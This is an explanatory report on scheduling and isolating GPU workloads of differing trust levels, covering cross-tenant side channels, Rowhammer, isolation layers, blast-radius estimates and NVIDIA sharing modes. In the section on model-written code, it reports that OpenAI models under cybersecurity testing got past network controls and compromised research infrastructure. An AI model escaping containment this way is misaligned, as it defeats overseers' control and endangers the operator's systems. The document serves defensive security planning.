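# Sharing and scheduling GPUs among workloads with different trust levels

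## Why GPUs are shared and what can go wrong between tenants

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but data centres now use them mainly for AI. They train models by adjusting the millions or billions of numerical weights that make up each one, and they run the finished models to answer requests, which is called inference. Because GPUs are expensive, the companies, universities and cloud providers that own them usually group them into clusters and let many tenants use the same machines. A tenant is a customer, team or program whose workloads the operator should keep separate from those of others.

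A cluster may run a company's own production model next to code that a stranger uploaded an hour ago. Operators can assign each workload a trust level based on how likely it is to be hostile or compromised. Trust level is separate from data sensitivity, since a hospital's diagnostic model can be entirely trustworthy and still contain confidential data. Running two workloads with very different trust levels on the same GPU is risky because they share many of its parts.

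### Inside a GPU cluster

A GPU does its work in compute units, which NVIDIA, the dominant maker, calls streaming multiprocessors. Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA described in 2025, has 160 of them. Each unit keeps recently used data in a small private cache, called L1, and all the units share a larger cache, called L2. The GPU memory (288 GB on Blackwell Ultra) sits behind L2 and holds the model's weights and the data in progress. Reads take longer at each successive level. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports about 20 nanoseconds for L1, 100 for L2 and 300 for GPU memory on the RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. A program can measure differences that large, so it can time its own reads to detect whether something else has been using the shared cache.

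Programs reach the GPU through the driver, which is privileged software on the host, the ordinary computer around the GPU. Each program normally gets its own GPU context, the counterpart of a process on a CPU, with its own address space and state. The GPU's memory management unit translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations, which normally stops one context from reading another's data. By default, contexts take turns using the whole chip, which is called time-slicing. An auditor can inspect only part of this system, because NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel modules but much of the logic that creates and schedules GPU work runs as closed firmware on the chip, according to *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

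A server typically holds several GPUs. NVIDIA's DGX B300 has eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, two CPUs, 2 TB of ordinary host memory, local drives and network cards. Each GPU can read and write host memory without the CPU copying the data, and the IOMMU limits which parts of that memory the GPU can reach. GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link, at up to 1.8 TB per second each. PCIe, the standard expansion bus, connects each GPU to the CPU at about a seventh of that speed. Some NVLink installations join 72 GPUs in one rack, and beyond the rack, network cards connect servers into a cluster.

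A scheduler assigns jobs to this hardware. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, runs containers, which are packaged programs that share the host's operating system. According to its *Schedule GPUs* documentation, Kubernetes gets its list of GPUs from a vendor's plugin, and users request GPUs much as they request processor time or memory. Users can request only whole GPUs unless the operator changes the setup.

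### Why operators share GPUs

Giving each workload a whole GPU wastes a lot of capacity. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* gives the example of a speech model that needs about 10 GB of GPU memory but occupies an entire GPU. Compute use on such GPUs is often between 0 and 10%.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) provides some of the most detailed measurements of GPU use. It sampled a university research cluster of 319 GPUs every tenth of a second and analysed ten days from fall 2024. Jobs used 29% of the cluster's compute capacity and 16% of its GPU memory, and half of the jobs averaged under 5% of their compute units. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed one GPU, and two days for a job that needed several. NVIDIA's standard monitoring command hides much of this unused capacity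 because it reports the share of time in which anything is running on the GPU. An A100, an older data-centre GPU, can show up as 100% busy when a job is using only one of its 108 compute units.

Cast AI's *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) puts average GPU utilization at 5% across tens of thousands of clusters on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. Cast AI sells software that raises utilization and took its measurements before customers had switched that software on, so 5% is probably near the low end of what clusters achieve. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, compare this figure with an academic review that found 25% to 50% utilization in the production clusters of Alibaba, Microsoft and other large firms, which still leaves at least half of a very expensive resource idle.

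Putting several tenants on one GPU recovers only some of this wasted capacity. Mamirov (2025), in *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling*, distinguishes GPU fragmentation, where a job uses only a fraction of its GPU, from node fragmentation, where free GPUs are scattered over many servers and no large job fits. Sharing helps with GPU fragmentation but does little for node fragmentation. Zhang and Liao found another kind of waste in Alibaba's records, where 52.7% of some 40 million job executions were placed on a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. Dividing GPUs more finely would not have started those jobs. An operator weighing the risks of sharing against its benefits should therefore not assume that sharing could recover all idle GPU time.

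Tenants can also share a GPU without running at the same time if the whole GPU is lent out while its owner is idle. *ModelLess* (2026) describes such a system for language-model services with few users. In a replay of one week's traffic, releasing each service's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request freed 47.8% of GPU time, and the owner reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day. Taking turns changes the security problem but does not remove it, because data left in memory could pass to the next tenant at each handover.

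### What a neighbour can do

Security engineers usually sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and researchers have demonstrated all three between tenants on one GPU.

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn what a tenant is doing or what data it holds. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes an attack that breaks confidentiality on a time-sliced GPU. The attacker runs an empty loop that needs slightly more than one turn to finish, and measures the total time. The GPU pauses the loop to give the victim a turn, so the measured time includes the victim's turn. Different models produce different sequences of turns. A classifier used these timings to identify which of 20 image-recognition models the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4% (a measure that combines missed and false identifications, where 100% is perfect).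 The attacker learned the model's design, but not its weights or training images.

Integrity means that outsiders cannot change a tenant's data or results. Lin and colleagues showed a failure on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also offer. They used Rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and a stored bit flips. ECC, the extra memory bits that repair single-bit errors, was off. One flipped bit cut accuracy by between 56% and 80% across five image-recognition models. A single bit can do this much damage because, in the 16-bit number format that these models used, flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which is far larger than the values the model adds to it.

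Availability means that a tenant's job keeps running at a usable speed. It is the easiest property to break, even by accident. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run at the same time inside one shared context. Liu and colleagues found that a fatal error in one process, such as reading an address outside its own memory, can destroy the shared context and end every other job in it. A trusted colleague's bug can do the same damage as a deliberate attack, so trust alone is not a good reason to share a GPU through MPS. More often, one tenant's heavy computation slows down the others, which engineers call the noisy-neighbour effect.

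### Co-residency and the two kinds of channel

All of these cases depend on co-residency, which means that two tenants' workloads are on the same physical GPU or server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that tenants on the same server can be exposed to each other even when they use different GPUs. In the experiment, the attacker and victim had separate GPUs with no NVLink between them, but both GPUs fetched data from host memory through the same memory controller. The attacker's reads of its own buffer slowed down when the victim moved data across many memory pages.

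Song and colleagues used this slowdown in two ways. One was a side channel, in which information leaks through timing or another side effect of shared hardware, without the victim's knowledge or cooperation. Their eavesdropper estimated the length of each answer from another tenant's language model, and the estimates put the answers in nearly the same order as their true lengths did (a rank correlation of 0.99). This worked on models that sent a steady stream of data to host memory, but a production serving system with bursty traffic did not leak measurably.

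In a covert channel, two programs cooperate and deliberately use the side effect to pass data. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a covert timing channel as one in which a party signals to another by varying its own use of a resource, which changes the other's response times. Covert channels matter most where an operator has cut a sensitive workload off from the network, because a compromised program inside it may still signal to an accomplice in a neighbouring workload. Song and colleagues reached 20 bits per second with almost no errors. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 13 seconds, while sending a gigabyte of model weights would take more than twelve years. A channel this slow therefore seriously threatens keys and passwords, though it hardly threatens the model itself.

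### The usual attacker

Researchers in this field mostly assume that the attacker is an ordinary tenant with no special privileges who runs their own code on a GPU. In the fullest description, by Song and colleagues, the attacker can allocate memory, run normal programs written for CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform) and read the GPU's clock. The attacker has no administrator rights, physical access or access to hardware performance counters, and cannot send requests to the victim's model. Anyone with a credit card can get this level of access from a cloud provider, and malware inside an otherwise legitimate job has it too.

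An attack that requires few privileges can still have several preconditions. Kim and colleagues had to train their classifier beforehand on the models the victim might be running. Lin and colleagues needed the victim's data to be in the same GPU memory bank as their own, with ECC off. An operator can often remove such preconditions even when nobody knows how to fix the underlying hardware.

Some people have less or more access than this model assumes. A person who only types prompts into a hosted chatbot has less, since they run no GPU code of their own. Kim and colleagues found that even JavaScript on a web page could not carry out their attack in practice. An administrator of the host has much more access and can read a tenant's memory without any of these techniques, unless special hardware protection is in place.

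### Four layers of separation

Operators enforce separation between tenants in several places at once. In its 2026 guidance on multi-tenant GPUs, Red Hat groups these places into four layers and calls the device layer "hardware" and the link layer "fabric".

| Layer | What the operator controls there | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Which tenant owns each physical GPU, and which host memory that GPU can reach | A GPU can read host memory that belongs to another tenant |
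| Link | Which GPUs can exchange data over NVLink or PCIe switches | Two tenants' GPUs sit on one open NVLink fabric |
| Scheduler | Which GPUs each job receives | Wrong labels send a job to a GPU reserved for someone else |
| Virtualization | Whether a tenant gets a whole GPU, a hardware partition or a share of its time | Two tenants who distrust each other take turns on one GPU |

At the virtualization layer, an operator chooses among time-slicing, MPS, hardware partitions (NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG) and GPU shares for virtual machines (NVIDIA's vGPU software).

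Red Hat's main claim is that isolation is only as strong as its weakest layer. Each of the four layers closes a different route to the same data, and an attacker needs only one open route. For example, if an operator gives each tenant whole GPUs and sets up the IOMMU perfectly but leaves NVLink open between tenants, the work on the device layer does nothing to stop traffic over the link. The scheduler can especially undo the other protections because it decides where to place tenants with every new job, and one wrong label can put two tenants together on hardware that the operator had carefully divided.

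Red Hat also says that most production failures in shared GPU environments come from misalignment between the layers, more than from hardware limits. This is plausible, but the company gives no incident counts. In its example, a scheduler gives one job two GPUs from separate NVLink groups, and the job runs slowly because the GPUs cannot communicate efficiently. The example does not involve one tenant seeing another's data.

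The scheme has gaps. Red Hat acknowledges one when it calls software maintenance an isolation layer in itself. Containers on one host share the host's kernel, so upgrading a driver for one tenant upgrades it for all of them. A shared memory controller is harder to address. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the victim and attacker had separate GPUs, separate IOMMU hardware and no NVLink, but the victim's activity still affected the attacker's read time. The difference was hundreds of nanoseconds when their traffic went through the same memory controller and less than a nanosecond when it went through different ones. Red Hat does advise placing a virtual machine's memory close to its GPU, but for performance, and two tenants whose GPUs are attached to the same CPU would still share a controller. To prevent this leak, an operator also has to keep tenants from sharing a memory controller.

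## Sorting workloads by trust and estimating the damage of a breach

Every workload on a shared cluster needs a harm level as well as a trust level. The harm level records how much damage would follow if an outsider could read or change what the workload holds. If an operator merges the two into a single "risk" label, a training run with secret weights and a program uploaded by a stranger would both count as high-risk. The label would not show that the training run needs protection from other workloads, while the stranger's program is a threat to them.

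An operator can set a workload's trust level by asking who wrote the code, who reviewed it and whose input it processes. The harm level depends on everything the workload could read, including passwords and access keys that it never uses. Google says its production services range from development experiments with no access to sensitive data to critical identity infrastructure. An identity service belongs at the top of the harm scale because it controls who can log in everywhere else, even if it stores very little.

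### Typical workloads

The labels below are starting points for a company that develops its own models and also sells computing time.

| Workload | Trust level | Harm if exposed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model (one of the most capable) | High | Very high | Known staff run reviewed code, but the weights are secret |
| Fine-tuning for a customer | Medium, or low if the customer supplies code | High | The job holds the customer's private data |
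| Public inference | Medium | High | Anyone can send input, and memory holds users' conversations |
| Research notebook | Medium | Varies | The author is known, but nobody has reviewed the code |
| Third-party code | Low | Usually low for the operator | The operator knows little about the author |
| Agents and training environments that run model-written code | Low | Low if the environment holds nothing valuable | No person has read the code before it runs |

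Frontier training gets the highest harm level because, as RAND explained in 2024, stolen weights give an attacker the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, along with a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model. A training job also contains the developer's methods, which can be far smaller than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code can convey some of these methods. Even the slow covert channel that Song and colleagues built could leak a thousand characters of code in less than seven minutes. An operator should therefore consider how small a job's most valuable secret is, as well as how much data the job holds.

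Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. If the existing model is secret, the job holds the provider's weights as well as the customer's data, and its harm level should be based on the more valuable of the two. Trust depends on what the customer can submit, because a customer who only uploads examples has much less control over the machine than one who uploads a training script.

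Research notebooks, in which a person writes and runs code a piece at a time, are hard to label because their code keeps changing. A notebook that plots test scores in the morning may load secret model weights in the afternoon. The operator has to either label a notebook by the most valuable thing its owner's account can open or limit what that account can open from a notebook.

Model-written code deserves a low trust level even when the developer's own model wrote it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes building more isolated sandboxes (restricted environments for running code) for workloads that execute model-written or otherwise untrusted code. These workloads include software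 that a model's output could compromise while the software processes it. By that standard, a program that grades a model's answers may need the same low trust level as the code the model wrote.

A developer can keep such code off its GPUs. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model-development platform, describes three separate clusters: one for the platform's management software, one for GPU work and one for testing agents. The agents' code runs in sandboxes with no outgoing network access and no route to internal systems. This arrangement suits agents that write ordinary programs, but it would not suit agents that write GPU code, since that code needs a GPU to run on.

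### Why an insider's job can have a low trust level

A job from a trusted employee's account can still be malicious if someone has stolen the account or tampered with a library that its code uses. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others install, reached two OpenAI employees' devices, though OpenAI said the attack did not breach customer data. The attack did not involve a GPU job, as far as the article shows, but employees often keep job-submission credentials on such devices.

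Employees can also be hostile. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) covers an alleged attempt to make secret recordings. Researchers cited the case as a reason for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

Anthropic's position on insiders has changed. A May 2025 revision to its safety policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers be able to show that even malicious employees with maximal access, including the chief executive, would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit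 to meeting it alone.

Departments within one company may need to be separated even if nobody is an attacker, because one department could accidentally see another's confidential plans. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company that runs coding assistants on its own GPUs. Several departments' source code, database layouts and requests sit together in GPU memory and host logs. The company uses MIG partitions for work outside its main model servers, along with network rules and a separate access token for each developer.

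Trust labels should therefore be assigned to jobs rather than people. The same researcher might submit a reviewed training program that deserves a high trust level and, an hour later, a notebook that installs a new package from the internet and deserves a lower one.

### What guidance for AI developers asks of shared clusters

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the scale that developers now use to discuss security. The report identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to state operations with very large resources.

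Several documents from 2026 turn this scale into rules for dividing a cluster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no outside connections that contains isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Every system that directly uses the protected weights, including those for training and inference, runs inside an enclave. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there, and the draft prohibits interactive coding, including notebooks. Research experiments that models write and run themselves go to confined machines elsewhere on the network.

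Only high-trust workloads can enter the area where a breach would do the most harm, and low-trust code can run only where there is less to steal. Under the draft, physical isolation, network segmentation and access controls enforce this boundary, so a partition on a shared GPU would not be enough. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even an undetected thief could not remove the weights in a useful amount of time. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the enclave's normal output. For the same reason, it offers little protection to a training method that fits in a few lines.

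This first draft is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It counts misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as insider threats, but does not yet contain measures specific to them. Anthropic also plans to search its development logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's approach from weights to methods. They identify 44 ways to attack and define five levels of protection. Their central principle is compartmentalization, which means that few people and systems should hold a complete method. Formal classification and network segmentation begin at the third level. They leave each organization to decide which methods deserve protection, so the operator still has to assign the harm labels.

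RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for finished models at SL5, the highest security level. They would have strict partitioning, one-way data links, and fixed software. Researchers who change their code every day could not work in such an inflexible facility, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response, and pilot projects.

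For most shared clusters, such as those at a university or a company, NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* is a more realistic first checklist than SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Starting from NIST's moderate baseline, the final version adapts 60 security controls to HPC systems, whose uses include AI training, and takes performance into account. In earlier slides for NIST's HPC working group, Guo (2024) listed the exploitation of multi-tenancy among the threats to a cluster's compute nodes.

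Even the leading developers appear to be well below the upper levels. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel biological or chemical weapons. But in December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the reviews put both companies at or just below level three, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. Either way, an operator should expect that a capable attacker may get in, and should work out in advance how far the attacker could go.

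### The blast-radius ladder

The blast radius of a workload is the set of other workloads and data that a fault or breach in it can reach. Anthropic used the term in October 2024, when it planned to divide its systems by type of asset to limit the damage from attacks. On a GPU cluster, blast radii can range from a single GPU context to the control plane, the software that controls what every server runs.

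Suppose a cluster has 100 servers with eight GPUs each, and the operator splits every GPU into seven MIG partitions, each assigned to a different tenant. Each server then holds 8 × 7 = 56 tenants, and the cluster holds 5,600. The counts below include the tenant where the breach starts.

| Rung | Example | Tenants reached |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU context | A program crashes on its own | 1 |
| One partition | A job uses up all its partition's memory | 1 |
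| One GPU | The GPU needs a reset | Up to 7 |
| One server with its driver | An attacker takes over the driver | 56 |
| One link domain (GPUs joined by NVLink) | A fault spreads across the links | 56 here; up to 504 in a 72-GPU rack |
| The control plane | An attacker takes over the scheduler | 5,600 |

MIG partitions look like separate devices, so it is easy to overlook that a breach could spread from one GPU to the whole server. Red Hat notes that MIG strongly isolates computing and memory, but its partitions share the GPU driver. It says SR-IOV, which AMD's Instinct GPUs use to present one device as several, provides more complete separation at the driver level but has more overhead. Tenants on the same hardware also share GPU firmware, so a faulty update can crash all of them.

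NVIDIA calls hosting several tenants on one server "inherently less secure" than hosting one, and recommends one tenant per server where possible. Following this advice would reduce the number of tenants a driver compromise could affect from 56 to one. It would not limit the damage from a compromise of the control plane, which would still manage every server.

An attacker can skip intermediate levels of access. If a small job holds a cluster administrator's access key, whoever compromises that job can go straight to the control plane. OpenAI's new network controls are meant to address this kind of jump, so that compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

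### Estimating the damage

An operator can combine likelihood and reach in one number, the expected number of tenants affected:

E = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p is the probability that an incident spreads to a given rung and stops there, and r is the number of tenants it reaches. Counting each incident only at the rung where it stops avoids counting it more than once.

The next table applies the formula to incidents that start on one particular server within a year. **All the probabilities are invented** to illustrate the calculation. Each cell gives the probability, then the expected number of tenants. The link domain has no separate row because it coincides with the server in this cluster.

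| Where the damage stops | Tenants reached | Baseline | Weaker driver | Weaker control plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context or partition | 1 | 20%: 0.20 | 20%: 0.20 | 20%: 0.20 |
| GPU | 7 | 10%: 0.70 | 10%: 0.70 | 10%: 0.70 |
| Server | 56 | 1%: 0.56 | 5%: 2.80 | 1%: 0.56 |
| Control plane | 5,600 | 0.01%: 0.56 | 0.01%: 0.56 | 0.1%: 5.60 |
| **Total** | | **2.02** | **4.26** | **7.06** |

In the baseline, GPU resets contribute the most to the total, so an operator might spend its money on preventing crashes. If the chance of a driver compromise rises to 5%, driver compromise becomes the largest item. If the chance of a control-plane breach rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, control-plane breaches make up about four-fifths of the total.

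The ranking is most sensitive to the probability of a control-plane breach, which is also the hardest to estimate. Such a breach reaches 800 times as many tenants as a GPU reset, so it contributes equally when it is only 1/800 as likely. Operators see enough resets to count them, but they can learn little from their own records about such rare breaches. Across 100 servers, the lower figure implies a control-plane breach about once a century and the higher one about once a decade. In either case, three years would probably pass without a breach (97% under the lower figure and 74% under the higher).

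The sum also counts all affected tenants equally. A GPU reset might force seven tenants to redo some work, while a driver compromise could expose data permanently. The driver and the control plane each contribute 0.56 in the baseline. But a control plane breach, though unlikely, could affect every tenant at once and put a cloud provider out of business, which occasional driver breaches on single servers would not do.

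All 100 servers probably run the same driver version, so an attacker with a working exploit could reuse it on any server where they can place a job. Each use would reach 56 tenants, but repeated use could eventually expose all 5,600.

Most importantly, one tenant's loss can outweigh all the others combined. Suppose one of the 56 tenants on a server holds secret weights worth 10,000 times as much as an ordinary tenant's data (another invented figure). A 1% chance of a driver compromise then carries an expected loss of 0.01 × (55 + 10,000), or about 100 ordinary tenants' worth, compared with 0.56 on a server with 56 ordinary tenants. The real figure could be higher, because an attacker who learns where the weights are will target that server. Moving this tenant to its own server would remove far more of the expected loss than any improvement for the other 55, so an operator should place workloads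 with a very high harm level first and use the sum only for the rest.

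## Choosing how to divide a GPU

Once the most sensitive workloads have their own servers, most of the rest will share GPUs, and the operator has to choose how. On NVIDIA hardware, the main options are time-slicing, MPS, vGPU, MIG and passthrough, listed roughly from least to most separation. Time-slicing and MPS are hard to rank because MPS can reserve compute units for a tenant but merges GPU contexts that time-slicing keeps separate.

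### Time-slicing

A program sends work to the GPU as kernels, which are functions that run on many GPU threads at once and have nothing to do with the operating system's kernel. Liu and colleagues describe how a kernel gets its turn under time-slicing, the GPU's default:

1. The program puts the kernel in a stream, a queue whose operations run in order.
2. The driver connects each stream to a channel, which passes commands to the GPU.
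3. The driver collects channels into a time-slice group. Each process normally has its own context and its own group.
4. A scheduler in the GPU hardware goes round the groups and gives each one a short turn.
5. During a turn, kernels from several channels in the group can run side by side, but no other group's kernels can.

A program has the whole GPU during its turn, even if it needs only a few compute units. NVIDIA has not fully disclosed how long a turn lasts, but Kim and colleagues measured turns and found a fixed upper limit.

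Vendors describe the isolation under time-slicing very differently. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a page of its MIG documentation, says every GPU context is protected from faults in other contexts. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* describes time-slicing as sharing "without isolation". Both descriptions are defensible, because separate address spaces stop one program from directly reading another's memory, but time-slicing doesn't limit how much memory or GPU time a program can take. One tenant can fill the GPU's memory and cause allocation errors for the others. Tenants also take turns using the same L2 cache.

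Time-slicing needs almost no setup and doesn't divide the GPU into fixed sizes. Its main drawback is that small jobs leave compute units idle during their turns.

### MPS

MPS removes this waste by running several programs in the same turn. A background server owns one GPU context, and the programs connect to it as clients. The server places all the clients' channels in that context and in a single time-slice group, so the hardware scheduler treats them as one program and can run their kernels together.

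Clients still have separate address spaces inside the shared context, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*. They share nearly everything else, including caches and memory bandwidth, and in most setups a fatal fault in one client also affects the others. By default, a server accepts clients from only one operating-system user, and other users wait for their own server to start. An optional mode lets different users' programs share a server, but NVIDIA warns that it does so "while dropping isolation between users". An auditor should treat the use of this mode on a cluster with several tenants as a serious finding.

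An operator can cap each client's memory and the percentage of GPU threads it may use. According to NVIDIA, the thread cap reserves nothing for the client, and kernels from different clients may still run on the same compute unit. NVIDIA suggests, as one strategy, giving each client twice an equal share, so four clients would each have a limit of 50%, for a total of 200%. Because the thread cap is not a reservation, Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* offers no hard guarantee of throughput.

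Static partitions do reserve compute units. They work on Ampere GPUs (the A100's generation) and later. On Hopper (the H100's generation) and later, they are allocated in chunks of eight compute units. Since driver r610, they also provide some fault isolation. Because each compute unit belongs to only one partition, the driver can tell which partition caused an error on it and stop only the client at fault. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* calls this isolation "partial" and does not guarantee that it will contain every failure. Clients cannot borrow idle compute units from other partitions, so the operator loses some of the flexibility that makes MPS attractive. The partitions divide only the compute units, so clients still share the L2 cache and memory bandwidth.

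MPS can also split some Blackwell GPUs into "locality domains", which look like smaller GPUs and are meant to improve speed by keeping compute units close to the memory they use. Domains on the same GPU can address each other's memory directly, and NVIDIA says they do not enforce strict memory or performance isolation, so they are no substitute for MIG.

### vGPU

vGPU shares a GPU among virtual machines (VMs), each of which has its own operating system and its own GPU driver. A manager program runs in the hypervisor, the software that hosts the VMs. It creates virtual GPUs, gives each a fixed part of the GPU's memory, and attaches them to VMs. Each VM sees what looks like a GPU of its own. The memory stays reserved until the operator destroys the virtual GPU, even if the VM is idle, according to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the software.

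In the ordinary form of vGPU, the VMs take turns on the compute units and never run at the same time. NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs* sets out three policies for dividing the time:

- **Best effort**, the default, lets a VM use time that the others leave idle. A demanding VM can slow down the rest.
- **Equal share** divides the time equally among the virtual GPUs that are running, so each share shrinks when another one starts.
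- **Fixed share** gives each virtual GPU a constant share. If three virtual GPUs of a given size fit on an A10 (a data-centre GPU common in cloud vGPU services), each gets a third of the time, even when it is alone on the GPU.

Under equal share, a tenant could tell from changes in its own speed when a neighbour starts or stops. Fixed share removes this clue but wastes the GPU time reserved for virtual GPUs that are idle or not yet created.

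Equal and fixed share both use strict rotation. With fewer than eight virtual GPUs, the default turn is 1/480 of a second, or about 2.1 milliseconds. Turns sometimes run over. To ensure that a VM gains little from this over many turns, the scheduler tracks each VM's total excess time, divides it by an averaging factor, and shortens the VM's next turn by the result. With a factor of 33, a VM that has accumulated 3.3 milliseconds of excess loses 0.1 milliseconds from its next turn.

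NVIDIA promises "strong hardware memory and fault isolation" for this mode, but that promise does not cover side channels. The VMs still share the last-level TLB, and *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang) shows that one VM can use it to spy on another. NVIDIA decided that this was not a bug.

Fixed memory sizes also waste space. An operator can put virtual GPUs of different sizes on one GPU, but each size can start only at certain points in memory. *Mixed Size VGPU Mode in Practice* (Denneman, 2026) describes an 80 GB GPU with a 10 GB gap that cannot hold an 8 GB virtual GPU. The gap runs from 10 to 20 GB, but the virtual GPU would have to start at 8 GB, where it would overlap the neighbour below, or at 16 GB, where it would overlap the one above.

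NVIDIA's pages also conflict on whether fixed share works with mixed sizes. The scheduling page includes an example of it, while *Heterogeneous vGPU* lists only best effort and equal share. An operator who needs fixed share with mixed sizes should test it on the exact software version in use.

### MIG

MIG divides the hardware itself, so tenants run at the same time on different parts of the chip. On an H100, the driver treats the GPU as eight memory slices and seven compute slices. The operator combines slices into GPU instances by choosing from a short list of profiles. The 3g.40gb profile, for example, has three compute slices and 40 GB of memory.

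Each instance gets its own compute units, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels. It also gets its own ports on the crossbar, the on-chip network between the compute units and the cache. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* describes "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system" and says that one client cannot affect another's work or scheduling. But *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, reports that on an H100, some operations in one instance measurably slowed certain memory reads in another. The paper also notes that MIG does not guarantee protection for the PCIe bus, which all the instances use to reach the CPU.

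An operator can split a GPU instance further into compute instances, which have their own compute units but share the GPU instance's memory and other engines. Tenants in different compute instances of the same GPU instance therefore lack most of the separation that MIG is known for. An auditor should check that each tenant has its own GPU instance, because tenants can share one even when MIG is on.

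The price of MIG is rigidity. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists only seven profiles for the 80 GB H100, one of which just adds media hardware to the smallest. Some layouts waste capacity even when every instance is full:

- Seven 1g.10gb instances use all the compute slices but leave one memory slice, or 10 GB, unused.
- Two 3g.40gb instances use all the memory but leave a seventh of the compute units idle.

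To change the layout, the operator must clear running jobs from the instances involved. The GPU never moves instances to make room, so whether a later job fits can depend on the order in which jobs start (Denneman, 2026, *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity*). MIG is also a poor match for large jobs that spread over several GPUs. AWS advises using whole GPUs when the GPUs must exchange data directly.

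MIG-backed vGPU gives each VM its own MIG instance, so VMs have separate compute and cache as well as separate operating systems. This is often the only way to share the newest large GPUs between VMs. On the HGX B200, a Blackwell server platform, for example, the only time-sliced virtual GPU takes the GPU's entire 180 GB, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types*.

Two smaller Blackwell models, the RTX PRO 6000 and 4500 Server Editions, also allow several VMs to take turns within one MIG instance. According to NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, the RTX PRO 6000 supports four instances with up to three VMs each, or 12 VMs in total. This suits an operator with several groups of tenants, since teams from the same company could take turns within one instance while an unrelated customer uses another. The operator has to label each VM's group correctly, because a VM placed in the wrong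 instance would share compute units and cache with tenants it was supposed to avoid.

### Passthrough

With passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a whole physical GPU to one VM, which runs its own GPU driver. No other tenant uses the GPU's compute units, caches or memory while it is assigned to that VM. The IOMMU lets the GPU access only the host memory that belongs to the VM.

Passthrough does not isolate the rest of the server, so it would not by itself close the host-memory timing channel that Song and colleagues built. The operator also has to clear the GPU before another tenant gets it.

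The smallest unit an operator can assign may be larger than one GPU. In the release notes for version 16 of its vGPU software, NVIDIA required that GPUs connected by NVLink all go to the same VM. Under that rule, a tenant who needs one GPU on a server with eight linked GPUs would tie up all eight.

Assigning a whole GPU to a container gives the same separation on the chip but weaker isolation outside it, because the container uses the host's shared driver.

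### AMD's equivalents

AMD's version of hardware partitioning is Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX), a mode of the MI300X data-centre GPU that Gu and colleagues consider similar to MIG. In CPX mode, each of the MI300X's eight compute chiplets appears to software as a separate GPU. The operator sets the memory layout separately, with at most four regions, so CPX divides compute more finely than memory. An auditor needs to check both settings. Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPU to test, but they thought CPX was similar enough to MIG to report their MIG findings to AMD.

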